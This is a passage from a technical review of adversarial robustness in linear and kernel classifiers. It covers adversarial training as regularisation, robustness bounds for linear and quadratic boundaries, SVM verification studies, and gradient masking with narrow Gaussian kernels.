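Feng and Paudice study how gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, finds the robust direction in logistic regression. They assume that some boundary through the origin classifies every example correctly under every allowed perturbation. Gradient descent then converges to the robust SVM's direction for any constant step size, whereas earlier proofs needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the number of inputs. But convergence is very slow. On the two-point data set, the gap between the current direction and the robust SVM's shrinks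 like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. If this formula already holds at a million steps, the direction is still about 11 degrees off.

For any number of steps T above a certain minimum, there is a data set on which the loss after T steps of gradient descent is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The loss also goes up again infinitely often. The construction is extreme, since it uses a single example with about 16T⁴ values, or 1.6 billion for T = 100. It is a reason to be wary of plain gradient descent on this problem, but not evidence that robust linear models are hard to train. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the problem's convexity to provide faster solvers for large data sets.

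Adversarial training often includes a separate penalty on the weights, and the choice of norm for that penalty matters too. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculated the error of such classifiers when the numbers of input features and examples grow in proportion. Penalising the weights with the dual of the attack's norm gave significantly better accuracy and robustness than other choices. When data were scarce, the choice mattered more as the perturbations grew. The exact results assume Gaussian inputs, so the size of the gain on images is an open question. A result in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) is consistent with this. For linear classifiers, that paper's own adversarial objective acts as a penalty on the dual norm of w.

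A different penalty suits an attacker who may change only a few features. If the total change across features is limited, the dual norm is the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute weight. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) found that SVMs with this penalty can drastically outperform standard SVMs against such sparse attacks, but that the standard SVM remains a good compromise when the attacker changes many features slightly. This fits the earlier malicious-document experiment, in which no value of C helped.

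### The same comparison in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and researchers have compared its adversarial and ordinary penalties in more detail. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training with a squared loss minimises the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)².

They compare it with ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared error, and the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁. They also compare it with the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest w that fits every training example exactly. This interpolator is the regression counterpart of the hard-margin SVM.

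When there are more inputs than training examples, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator for every budget up to a threshold that can be calculated from the data. Ridge regression and the lasso only approach it as λ goes to zero. A single training example with y = 1 and an input x of length 1 shows the difference. If w = ax, the adversarial loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For any ε below 1 the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, and for any ε above 1 it is at a = 0. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows. Similarly, for the SVM, a budget below the hard margin has no effect on the boundary, and a very large budget makes the weights zero.

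Adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression when the attacker has a Euclidean budget, and to the lasso when the budget is per-pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this for data in which every output is positive and each input variable averages zero, as long as the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. All the errors then have the same sign and their average is fixed, so the attacker's contribution depends only on the size of the weight vector w. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, the lasso and per-pixel adversarial training gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the penalty varied.

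Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. The best theoretical setting for the lasso depends on how noisy the outputs are, which is usually unknown, whereas the corresponding ε stays the same when the noise is multiplied by a constant.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, describe a family of problems that includes both shared and separate budgets. Each example has its own budget tᵢ, and the attacker must keep the average of tᵢᵖ to at most δᵖ. As p goes to infinity, every example gets the same budget δ, which is adversarial training. At p = 2, the attacker can shift budget towards the examples with large errors, which gives a known variant of the lasso that penalises the square root of the average squared error. For p below 2, the worst case is infinite because the squared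 error grows faster than the budget used as data moves far away. The hinge loss grows only in proportion to the distance, so Xu and colleagues could let their attacker pool the budget completely.

### Measured gains

If Euclidean adversarial training and tuning C give the same set of boundaries, any measured gain from adversarial training must come from how the experimenters chose the settings. Olfat and Aswani compared the two approaches on MNIST 0s and 1s. Their adversarially trained linear SVM, with a Euclidean budget, classified 99.6 per cent of test images correctly at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 97.9 per cent at 1.0, compared with 94.0 and 92.1 per cent for the standard SVM. Some value of C would have given the standard SVM the same boundary, so the gap reflects a poor choice of C in cross-validation, not a weakness of the squared penalty.

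*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) tests an adversarially trained linear SVM on MNIST 1s and 7s against four attacks. Two, the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version, could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest Euclidean change that causes a misclassification, and the ZOO attack uses only the model's outputs. The undefended model in the comparison was an SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

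| Attack | Undefended kernel SVM | Adversarially trained linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Multi-step gradient | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| ZOO | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The linear model did better against two attacks, worse against one and equally well against another. On 8s and 9s it did worse than the undefended kernel SVM against all four, for example 84.7 per cent compared with 91.4 per cent under ZOO. These figures cannot show how much adversarial training helps a linear model, because they include no ordinary linear SVM for comparison.

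There is a further oddity. For a linear model, the single-step attack is already the strongest possible under a per-pixel limit, so the multi-step version should do no more damage. Yet on CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks, the linear model's accuracy was 70.0 per cent under the first and 60.4 per cent under the second. The two columns probably did not attack the same model in the same way. The linear SVM also took about eight hours to train on the 1s and 7s, against less than ten minutes for the kernel SVM, but this mostly reflects the general-purpose convex solver that Wu and colleagues used for it. (They went on to train kernel SVMs adversarially by bounding the attack in the kernel's own space, a bound that Yadav and colleagues call often over-conservative.)

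### Rewarding the average distance

Average-margin regularisation, proposed by Olfat and Aswani, rewards a high average score. C sets an upper bound on each multiplier αᵢ, and the reward adds a lower bound, which changing C alone cannot do. If the reward has strength μ, every multiplier must be at least μ/(1 + μ) of the upper bound, so with μ = 1 the easiest example counts at least half as much as the hardest. As μ grows, the lower bound approaches the upper bound and w approaches the nearest-centroid direction.

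On the MNIST 0s and 1s, this model was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one at a perturbation size of 1.0. With no error bars reported, this difference is weak evidence that the floor itself helps.

Their constructed example does not settle the matter either. The reward produces the direction (11, 2), which is also the nearest centroid direction of the sample, so an ordinary SVM with a small enough C has the same boundary. The proof rules this out by assuming a penalty so weak that every training example lies on or beyond the edge of the strip. The model with the reward makes fewer errors under small and large attacks. It makes more errors when the attack budget is between 1.34 and 2.24, because the reward brings the boundary closer to (1, 2).

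Mixing a ceiling and a floor, or penalising ‖w‖₁ or the largest weight, can produce boundaries that no single value of C gives. None of these methods distinguishes a change that preserves the true label from one that turns a 3 into a 7, because each represents the attacker only by the size of the change.

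## Do SVMs with curved boundaries need larger input changes than linear ones?

The soft-margin penalty can turn or shift a linear SVM's boundary but cannot bend it. Fawzi and colleagues calculated how far images can lie, on average, from any flat boundary, then measured whether images lie farther from the boundaries of curved SVMs. The curved boundaries were two to four times as far from handwritten digits as the flat one was, but hardly any farther from photographs.

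### The limit for flat boundaries

The distance of a misclassified image counts as positive in ρ_adv but as negative in the average signed distance. For a linear classifier, therefore,

ρ_adv = average signed distance + 2RD,

where R is the share of misclassified images and D is their mean distance from the boundary. With classes of equal size, the average signed distance is ½‖x̄₊ − x̄₋‖ cos δ, where δ is the deviation angle, so it is at most half the distance between the class means. If b = 0 and no image is longer than M, then D is at most M. This gives the bound that Fawzi and colleagues published:

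ρ_adv ≤ ½‖x̄₊ − x̄₋‖ + 2MR.

If b is not zero, the boundary can lie farther from the images and the error term doubles to 4MR.

The bound holds for every w, so no penalty or training method can produce a linear classifier that exceeds it. If the class means are close, the boundary of an accurate linear classifier must also be close to the images on average. Fawzi and colleagues expect close means in many vision tasks, because objects of one class vary so much in position and shape that their average image is a blur.

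### The limit for quadratic boundaries

The simplest curved boundaries come from a quadratic score xᵀAx, which is a weighted sum of squares and products of pixel values, with the weights in a symmetric matrix A. In coordinates zᵢ along A's orthonormal eigenvectors, the products disappear and the score is Σ λᵢzᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. Some eigenvalues must be positive and some negative, or the score would never change sign and every image would get the same label.

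Suppose an image has a positive score f, and the most negative eigenvalue is −ν. If an attacker moves the matching coordinate away from zero by √(f/ν), the score falls by at least f, which is enough to reach the boundary. The distance to the boundary is therefore at most √(f/ν). Averaging over all the images leads to

ρ_adv ≤ 2√( K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖_* + 2M²KR ).

The matrices C₊ and C₋ contain the average product of each pair of pixel values in the positive and negative classes, and p₊ and p₋ are the classes' shares of the data. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference. K, which is at least 1, limits how much the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A may differ in size.

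The published formula has M where it should have M², which makes no difference for images of length 1. The bound is also twice as large as it needs to be. The proof sorts the images into four groups by true and predicted class, applies Jensen's inequality to each group separately, and picks up a factor of 2 when it adds the groups together. Applying the inequality once to all the images removes this factor.

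Two classes with the same mean can still differ in their average products, so the quadratic limit can be high where the linear limit is close to zero. But a high limit does not guarantee that a robust quadratic classifier exists or that training will find one. Fawzi and colleagues say they have not shown that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

### Vertical and horizontal lines

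They illustrate the difference with an artificial problem in which both kinds of classifier are perfectly accurate. Each image is a square of d pixels containing a single line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Line pixels have a base value of 1 and background pixels 0. A small amount a is then added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class.

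A linear classifier cannot use the direction of the line, as a person would, because each pixel is part of a line equally often in both classes. Without the brightness shift, the two class means would be identical and no flat boundary could separate the images. With the shift, a linear classifier can separate them without errors by adding up all the pixels and comparing the total with a threshold. Every image then lies √d·a from the boundary. This is half the distance between the class means, and therefore the largest distance a linear classifier without errors can achieve. To reach the boundary, an attacker only has to change every pixel by a.

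For 2 × 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line. Let u be half the difference between the column sums, and v half the difference between the row sums. The score is u² − v². A vertical line has u = ±1 and v = 0, and a horizontal line has u = 0 and v = ±1. The brightness shift a cancels out of both u and v. The boundary is where |u| = |v|. A nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is (½, ½), at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. Reaching it means moving half the brightness of one line pixel to the diagonally opposite pixel, which makes the image equally vertical and horizontal.

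With a = 0.05, the linear classifier's robustness is 0.1, about a seventh of the quadratic classifier's. If a is greater than 0.354, the linear classifier is more robust, because brightness is then the larger difference between the classes. The advantage of a curved boundary therefore depends on how the classes differ.

The example also works for larger images. If the score compares variation between columns with variation between rows, the quadratic classifier's robustness is √((√d − 1)/2), which is 1.41 for 5 × 5 images. For that size, Fawzi and colleagues also checked the linear bound by trying every way a flat boundary can divide the ten possible images. The bound was exact for classifiers without errors and reasonably close for the others. However, its error term grows quickly. With a = 0.02, a single error among the ten images raises the bound from 0.1 to about 1.0.

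### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues then trained five SVMs to tell MNIST 4s from 5s, using 2,000 training and 1,000 test images. They shifted each digit at random by up to three pixels in each direction. They also trained five SVMs to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from automobiles, using 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. All images had a length of 1. In the table, a smaller σ² means a narrower, more flexible RBF kernel.

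| SVM | Digits: training / test error | Digits: ρ_adv | Photographs: training / test error | Photographs: ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.8% / 7.0% | 0.08 | 14.5% / 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0% / 1.0% | 0.19 | 4.2% / 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0% / 0.6% | 0.24 | 4.0% / 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 1 | 0% / 1.1% | 0.16 | 7.6% / 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0% / 0.5% | 0.32 | 0% / 13.1% | 0.06 |

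On the digits, all four curved boundaries were more accurate than the linear one and lay farther from the images. Within each kernel family, the more flexible model was more robust. The average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72. ρ_adv was 11 per cent of this distance for the linear SVM and 44 per cent for the narrower RBF kernel.

Almost none of this appears in the photographs. The degree-2 SVM had a lower average than the linear SVM, and two of the other three matched the linear one. Because the figures are rounded to two decimal places, the difference between 0.03 and 0.04 could be almost nothing or as much as 0.02. Only the narrower RBF kernel did better, at 15 per cent of the corresponding distance (0.39). Accuracy still improved, and the degree-3 SVM made about 30 per cent fewer test errors than the linear one with no measurable gain in robustness.

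Fawzi and colleagues conclude that none of the five models captured what distinguishes an airplane from an automobile. They suggest using an even more flexible family of models or finding a better way to train the existing ones.

However, the two experiments did not test the same range of flexibility. At σ² = 0.1, the kernel width σ is 0.32, so the nearest image of the other class is 2.3 widths away for the digits but only 1.2 for the photographs. A kernel of a given width can therefore isolate a digit from the other class much better than it can isolate a photograph. A narrower kernel might have helped more with the photographs, although later studies (covered in the next section) show that narrowing a kernel can also do harm.

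SVMs with polynomial boundaries were still much more sensitive to deliberate changes than to random noise. For the degree-3 SVM on digits, random changes had to reach a length of 2.51 before 1 per cent of them altered the label, about ten times the adversarial distance. On photographs, the corresponding length was 0.89, about 22 times the adversarial distance. These ratios are close to those for the linear SVMs.

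### How much do the bounds explain?

Fawzi and colleagues left out the error terms when they compared the bounds with the data, and these terms make a large difference for the linear SVMs.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between the class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Linear bound including training errors, with b = 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Measured, linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic bound without the error term, with K = 1 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
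| Measured, degree-2 SVM | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

For the photographs, the full linear bound is nearly nine times the measured value and almost as large as the distance between the classes, so the theorem alone does not explain why this SVM was so fragile. The bound is for the worst case, in which misclassified images lie as far from the boundary as possible. Most of them probably lie close to it. If misclassified images are no farther from the boundary than the average image, ρ_adv can be at most the figure in the first row divided by 1 − 2R. This limit is about 0.15 for the digits and 0.08 for the photographs, roughly twice the measured values. With this extra assumption, close class means are a good explanation for the fragility of both linear SVMs.

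The quadratic bound explains much less. If a classifier makes no errors on the training images, moving an image to the nearest training image of the other class must change its predicted label, so ρ_adv cannot exceed that distance, which is given in the last row of the table. The published quadratic bounds are about twice that distance, so they add no further constraint. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 lowers them to 0.70 and 0.44, which still helps very little. The bounds also assume K = 1, the smallest possible value, and a larger K would raise them. The theorem may not even apply to the degree-2 SVMs, because it covers scores of the form xᵀAx with no separate offset.

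Fawzi and colleagues take the large quadratic bound as a sign that training could make quadratic classifiers more robust. They may be right, but such a loose bound is weak evidence. The case for flexibility rests on the lines example and the measured distances.

### Flexibility or the penalty?

The experiment varied the kernel and set the penalty by cross-validation, which tends to choose a weaker penalty than the one that gives the largest average distance. Some of the difference between the linear and curved SVMs could therefore come from the penalty. We can use the class means to estimate how much.

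On the digits, the linear SVM's average distance was 0.08, while half the distance between the class means was 0.14. With balanced classes, the cosine of the deviation angle can be at most 0.08/0.14, so the boundary had turned at least 55 degrees from that of the nearest centroid classifier. A smaller C would have turned it back and raised the average signed distance, but never above 0.14. Both polynomial SVMs exceeded 0.14, at 0.19 and 0.24, with no training errors. So did the narrower RBF kernel, at 0.32. On this evidence, no choice of C could have made the linear SVM match them. The wider RBF kernel, at 0.16, is too close to the limit to support the same conclusion.

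On the photographs, the best curved SVM had an average signed distance of 0.06, equal to the limit for linear classifiers. The nearest centroid classifier reaches this limit by definition. A linear SVM with a strong enough penalty could therefore have matched the curved SVM, the most flexible model in the experiment, on this measure, though probably with more errors. Of the photograph results, only the better accuracy requires a curved boundary to explain it.

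A better choice of C might have helped the curved SVMs too. The experiment therefore compares models that people would get by tuning for accuracy, and the most robust models from each family might rank differently. The linear SVMs' lower accuracy is less of a problem, because under this definition of ρ_adv errors can only add to a linear model's average, so they cannot explain why it was low.

Randomly shifting the digits may have put the linear SVM at an extra disadvantage. Shifts blur the average 4 and the average 5, which probably brings the class means closer together and lowers the limit for flat boundaries. The gap might be smaller with centred digits. The experiments also used only one pair of classes from each data set and no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how typical either result is.

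### Distances measured from training images

Fawzi and colleagues averaged the distances over the training images, which probably favours flexible models. The nearest neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training image, shows how large this effect can be. To change the label of a training image x, an attacker must reach a point at least as close to some image z of the other class as to x, so the change must be at least half the distance from x to z. The average change needed over the training images is at least 0.36 for the digits and 0.19 for the photographs, more than for any SVM in the experiment.

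A new image has no such protection, because it may lie almost on the boundary between two neighbours. An RBF SVM with a narrow kernel is somewhat similar because each training example affects only the inputs around it. Its 0.32 on the digits, close to the nearest neighbour figure, may therefore be higher than the average for new digits. Polynomial kernels do not give each training example its own small region, so their results are probably less inflated. Still, distances from the test images would have been a better measure for all five models.

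RBF boundaries can also be very lopsided. Fawzi and colleagues report that these SVMs often assigned only "small pockets" of the input space to one class and the rest to the other. The distance that random noise must cover can then be infinite for one class, so they omitted this distance for RBF kernels. Averaging adversarial distances over both classes can hide a similar imbalance.

### Why attacks overstate curved boundaries

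To estimate the distances, Fawzi and colleagues searched for an input change r that minimises c‖r‖ plus a penalty for keeping the original label. They tried different values of c to find the largest one for which r still changes the label. Like other attacks on curved boundaries, this search can return a larger change than necessary.

The 2 × 2 lines show how this can happen. The shortest change alters the difference between the columns and the difference between the rows equally. But at the original image of a vertical line, the score u² − v² has no slope in v, so a gradient method that starts there, such as *DeepFool*, changes only u. It approaches the boundary at a distance of 1 instead of 0.71, which is 41 per cent too large. Starting from a slightly different point would avoid the problem in this case, but it is not guaranteed to work in general.

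The digit result would be overturned if the search had overstated the distances enough that the true averages were no higher than the linear limit of 0.14. For the degree-2 SVM, this would take an overstatement of about a third, which is quite possible. For the narrower RBF kernel, the distance found would have to be more than double the true one, which is less likely.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived distances within which no change to the input can alter the label. For two classes, the guarantee depends on the steepest slope of the score within a radius R of the image. The boundary is at least as far away as the smaller of R and the score divided by that slope, and R can be chosen to make this guaranteed distance as large as possible. For a linear classifier, the slope is ‖w‖ everywhere, so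 the guarantee equals the exact distance to the boundary.

For the quadratic classifier of lines, the score is 1 and the steepest slope within distance R is 2(1 + R). The largest guaranteed distance is 0.37, reached when R = 0.37. The true distance, 0.71, lies between this guarantee and the gradient method's estimate of 1. Hein and Andriushchenko also derived the guarantee for Gaussian kernels, but they describe it as "not very tight" because they bound each pair of training examples separately and add up the worst cases.

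### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the experiment of Fawzi and colleagues with average Euclidean distances and more data. The study with the closest method is *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (Su and Li, 2022). Su and Li attacked linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs on MNIST and an RBF SVM on CIFAR-10 dogs and trucks. They numerically solved the conditions that the smallest label-changing perturbation must satisfy. With a suitable setting, their attack changed the label of every image. But they did not report average distances, and a solution of these conditions need not be the shortest change when the boundary is curved.

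Their pictures do suggest that the perturbations differ in kind. As the polynomial degree rose or the RBF kernel narrowed, the perturbations of a few sample digits looked more and more like the digits themselves. This fits the idea that an attacker must change the visible shape to fool a flexible SVM, though a handful of images is weak evidence.

Two other studies used proofs instead of attacks, so their figures can understate a model's robustness but not overstate it. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, let every pixel vary by up to δ and calculated a range guaranteed to contain all the resulting scores. If the whole range is on one side of zero, no such change can alter the label. These ranges are often too wide. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, because it treats the two copies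 of x as unrelated. Ranzato and Zanella reduced this problem by tracking which pixel each part of the uncertainty came from.

They trained SVMs on all ten MNIST digits with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels, and could prove the most images robust for the RBF kernel. The comparison left out misclassified images, about 7 per cent for the linear kernel and 3 per cent for the others, which if anything helped the linear SVM by removing more of its difficult cases. For two classes, the method gives an exact result when the boundary is flat but only a lower limit when it is curved. With ten classes, combining the votes of 45 two-class SVMs makes the results somewhat less tight for every kernel. The RBF kernel's lead is therefore probably real and larger than the proofs show.

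In a smaller test on the first 100 test images, with δ = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proofs covered every image for the RBF SVM and 96.7 per cent for a degree-9 polynomial SVM. The 96.7 per cent figure is a lower limit, so the true shares could be equal.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) confirms that the earlier proofs underestimated the RBF kernel's robustness. It uses an optimisation method that gives tighter limits for two-class SVMs with the same training settings, on two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items. The new method proved the same share of images robust as the old one for linear kernels, the same share or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and a larger share for RBF kernels on all four pairs.

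Both studies limit the change to each pixel, so they do not directly confirm the Euclidean distances reported by Fawzi and colleagues. But they show an advantage for at least one kind of curved boundary on test images, without relying on an attack. Neither covers colour photographs, where the original evidence was weakest.

The size of the training set may also affect robustness. Ranzato and Zanella trained RBF SVMs on between 1,000 and 60,000 digits and found that those trained on more images were less provably robust, which they attribute to overfitting. Another possible reason is that a larger training set usually produces more support vectors, each of which adds uncertainty to the calculated range. If overfitting is the cause, the RBF SVMs that Fawzi and colleagues trained on only 2,000 digits may look more robust than they would have with the full data set.

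## How do the width and smoothness of a kernel affect sensitivity?

The width of a Gaussian kernel controls how much the boundary can curve. A very wide kernel gives almost the same boundary as a linear SVM, while a very narrow one lets the boundary wrap around single training examples. Models with narrower kernels often resist attacks better, but a narrow kernel can also leave an attacker without useful gradients. In that case, the boundary may be closer to the input than a failed attack suggests.

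### From a flat boundary to the nearest neighbour

Let the width be σ = 1/√(2γ). If σ is much larger than the distances between images, the kernel is approximately

1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖x′‖² + 2γ x·x′.

The products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero, so the terms 1 and γ‖x‖² cancel from the score, leaving a constant plus 2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ xᵢ·x, which is linear in x. The matching linear SVM has a penalty of 2γC rather than C, so widening the kernel at a fixed C strengthens the regularisation as well as flattening the boundary. Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, conclude that anyone who has fully tuned a Gaussian kernel need not consider a linear SVM.

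If σ is much smaller than the distances between images, each training example affects only its own neighbourhood. With classes of equal size and a large enough C, all examples get the same weight, b is zero, and each input takes the label of the nearest training example. If one class is slightly larger, every input far from the data gets that class's label. With 51 examples in one class and 49 in the other, b is 0.02, and the smaller class's label applies only in a pocket of radius 2.8σ around each of its examples. Halving σ therefore halves the distance from those examples to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues saw pockets like these in their RBF experiments.

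### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Most attacks on curved boundaries follow the gradient of the score. A training example at distance r contributes a slope proportional to 2γr·exp(−γr²). This slope peaks at 0.61/σ one kernel width (σ) from the example, then falls to 0.033/σ at three widths and about 2 × 10⁻²¹/σ at ten. With a narrow kernel, the score is therefore almost perfectly flat in most of the input space.

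The gradient can also lead an attacker away from the boundary. Suppose each input is a single number, with one positive training example at 0 and one negative example at 6. By symmetry, the boundary is at 3 for any value of γ. An attacker starts at −1, which is 4 from the boundary, and moves in whichever direction lowers the score. Moving left lowers it by increasing the distance from the positive example, while moving right lowers it by approaching the negative one. The effect of the negative example is stronger only if γ is below ln 7/48, or about 0.0405. At γ = 0.040 the attacker moves right and crosses the boundary, but at γ = 0.041 the attacker keeps moving left and the attack fails, although the boundary is still at 3.

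Researchers call this gradient masking: the model looks robust because the attack gets useless gradients, not because the boundary is far away.

### Did the boundary move, or did the attack fail?

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found such a threshold on real images. They trained RBF SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and gave a gradient attack 30 steps to change each label.

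| γ | Width σ | 1s relabelled as 2s | 3s relabelled as 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 100% | 53.4% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 36.3% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5% | 5.3% |

For the 1s, most of the drop came between γ = 0.1, where 90.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, and γ = 0.125. Test accuracy stayed between 98.6 and 99.8 per cent throughout. (The models in the last row also had a much smaller C, though Han and Rubinstein report that C mattered much less than γ.)

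They could predict the drop in success rate from the training data. For each support vector, they checked whether the nearest support vector of the other class was within a distance of 2/√γ. At that distance the kernel has fallen to 0.018, so this check roughly shows whether the other class still influences the gradient. For the 1s, the share of support vectors that met this condition fell from 100 per cent at γ = 0.05 to 35 per cent at γ = 0.125, almost exactly in step with the success rate.

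A second attack shows that the ordinary gradient attack's low success rate was due to the method itself, at least with ten classes. The second attack lowers the ratio of the highest class score to the second highest, rather than the score of the current class, so it can't succeed merely by shrinking both. Against ten-class MNIST models with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeded about 24 per cent of the time and the ratio attack 100 per cent, so the boundary was within reach even when the ordinary attack failed. Counting only successes, the total absolute change per image was about 18 for both attacks.

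Under the ratio attack, the narrow-kernel SVMs were slightly easier to fool than the linear ones. The average total change was between 17.4 and 18.1 for the five RBF models and between 19.3 and 20.9 for five linear SVMs with C = 1,000. The difference may mean little because the attack doesn't search for the smallest change, but it doesn't support the idea that a narrow kernel pushed the boundary away.

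The ratio attack can fail when the second-highest score is negative, and it succeeded only 71.2 per cent of the time on USPS, another digit dataset. It is useless with two classes, where one score is always minus the other, so the two-class results in the table lack a direct check. Han and Rubinstein write that they are not suggesting that a larger γ makes a model robust.

### Width, smoothness and ridge penalty in a larger study

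Yadav and colleagues later made a much broader comparison. Their image datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained kernel models with three losses: the hinge loss of the SVM, the squared loss of ridge regression and the logistic loss. For each type of model, they searched a grid of settings and attacked the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images, so the settings were chosen for accuracy rather than robustness.

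The main attack takes 100 gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. A second version adapts its step size.

The kernels came from the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter ν and a length scale σ. At ν = ½, the kernel is the Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which has a sharp peak at each training example. As ν grows, the peak becomes rounder and the kernel approaches the Gaussian.

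For ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, but often lower accuracy on unaltered images. For the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the data set. The Laplacian result is easier to trust because that kernel decays much more slowly, which leaves a much larger gradient for an attacker to use. At a distance of ten length scales, the Laplacian kernel is still 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the Gaussian is about 2 × 10⁻²².

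Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. Yadav and colleagues kept σ fixed while they varied ν, but this doesn't fully isolate smoothness. At a distance of half a length scale, the Laplacian kernel has dropped to 0.61 and the Gaussian only to 0.88. The less smooth kernel is effectively narrower near each example, so width may explain part of the effect.

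The ridge penalty, which plays the role of 1/C, made little difference until it was large. On the three greyscale data sets, a large penalty improved robustness to larger perturbations but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. On SVHN it gave no consistent benefit. A weak effect is unsurprising with a narrow kernel. If the training examples are so far apart that they barely affect one another, a penalty λ divides every coefficient by about 1 + λ, which leaves the boundary where it was. The penalty can rotate a linear SVM's boundary because all the examples share one weight vector.

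### Kernels against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues' main finding is that kernel models are more robust than neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They compared kernel models with fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and the much larger WideResNet. The table gives robust accuracy under gradient attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

| Model | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
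|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 66.3% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 69.1% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 73.0% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
| Gaussian SVM | 50.7% | 49.5% | 3.9% or 16.2% |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 72.3% | not given | 73.4% |
| LeNet | 26.9% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | 0.02% | 30.7% | 0.05% |

On FashionMNIST, every kernel model in the table far outperforms both networks. On KMNIST, however, the detailed results show the Gaussian SVM performing worse than LeNet at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 40/255, although the main text states that both the Gaussian and Laplacian SVMs outperform LeNet.

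For the Gaussian SVM at 40/255, the paper's main text gives 16.2 per cent, while its appendix gives 3.9 per cent under a gradient attack. If both figures describe the same model, the lower one is right, because robustness should be judged by the most effective attack.

Gaussian logistic regression, at 73.4 per cent, is the outlier. Neither the kernel nor the loss alone explains this, because accuracy collapses at this budget for both the Gaussian SVM and Laplacian logistic regression. Very strong regularisation may be the reason. Yadav and colleagues trained the logistic models by gradient steps and tuned the length scale and the learning rate. The first steps weight all the examples similarly, much as a small C does, so stopping early would have a similar effect. The model's lower accuracy on unaltered FashionMNIST images, 87.0 per cent compared with 89.6 per cent for the Gaussian SVM, fits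 this explanation.

Gaussian logistic regression also beat adversarially trained networks. At 40/255 on KMNIST, an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0 per cent and a fully connected network 20.1 per cent. However, these networks had trained against changes of only 16/255, and adversarial training offers no guarantee against larger changes than those used in training.

Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel models to resist attack by adding a loss penalty on the size of the score's gradient at each training example. For a linear model, that gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty would reduce to a multiple of ‖w‖₁. A ten-class KMNIST kernel model trained with this penalty correctly classified 88.4 per cent of unaltered images and 82.4 per cent of images under attack at 20/255. Training took about a day, compared with half a minute without the penalty.

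### How good was the check for gradient masking?

To test for masking, Yadav and colleagues ran an attack called SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. It nudges an image in random directions, records how the loss changes and estimates a gradient from the differences. If this cruder attack does more damage than one that uses the true gradients, the gradients must be misleading.

The check found one clear case in which the gradient attack overestimated robustness. To save computation, some models replace the Laplacian kernel with an approximation built from thousands of random wave-like functions. On KMNIST at 8/255, one of these kept 84.6 per cent accuracy under the gradient attack but only 30.1 per cent under SPSA. Some of the waves oscillate so rapidly that the local slope is a poor guide to how the score changes farther away.

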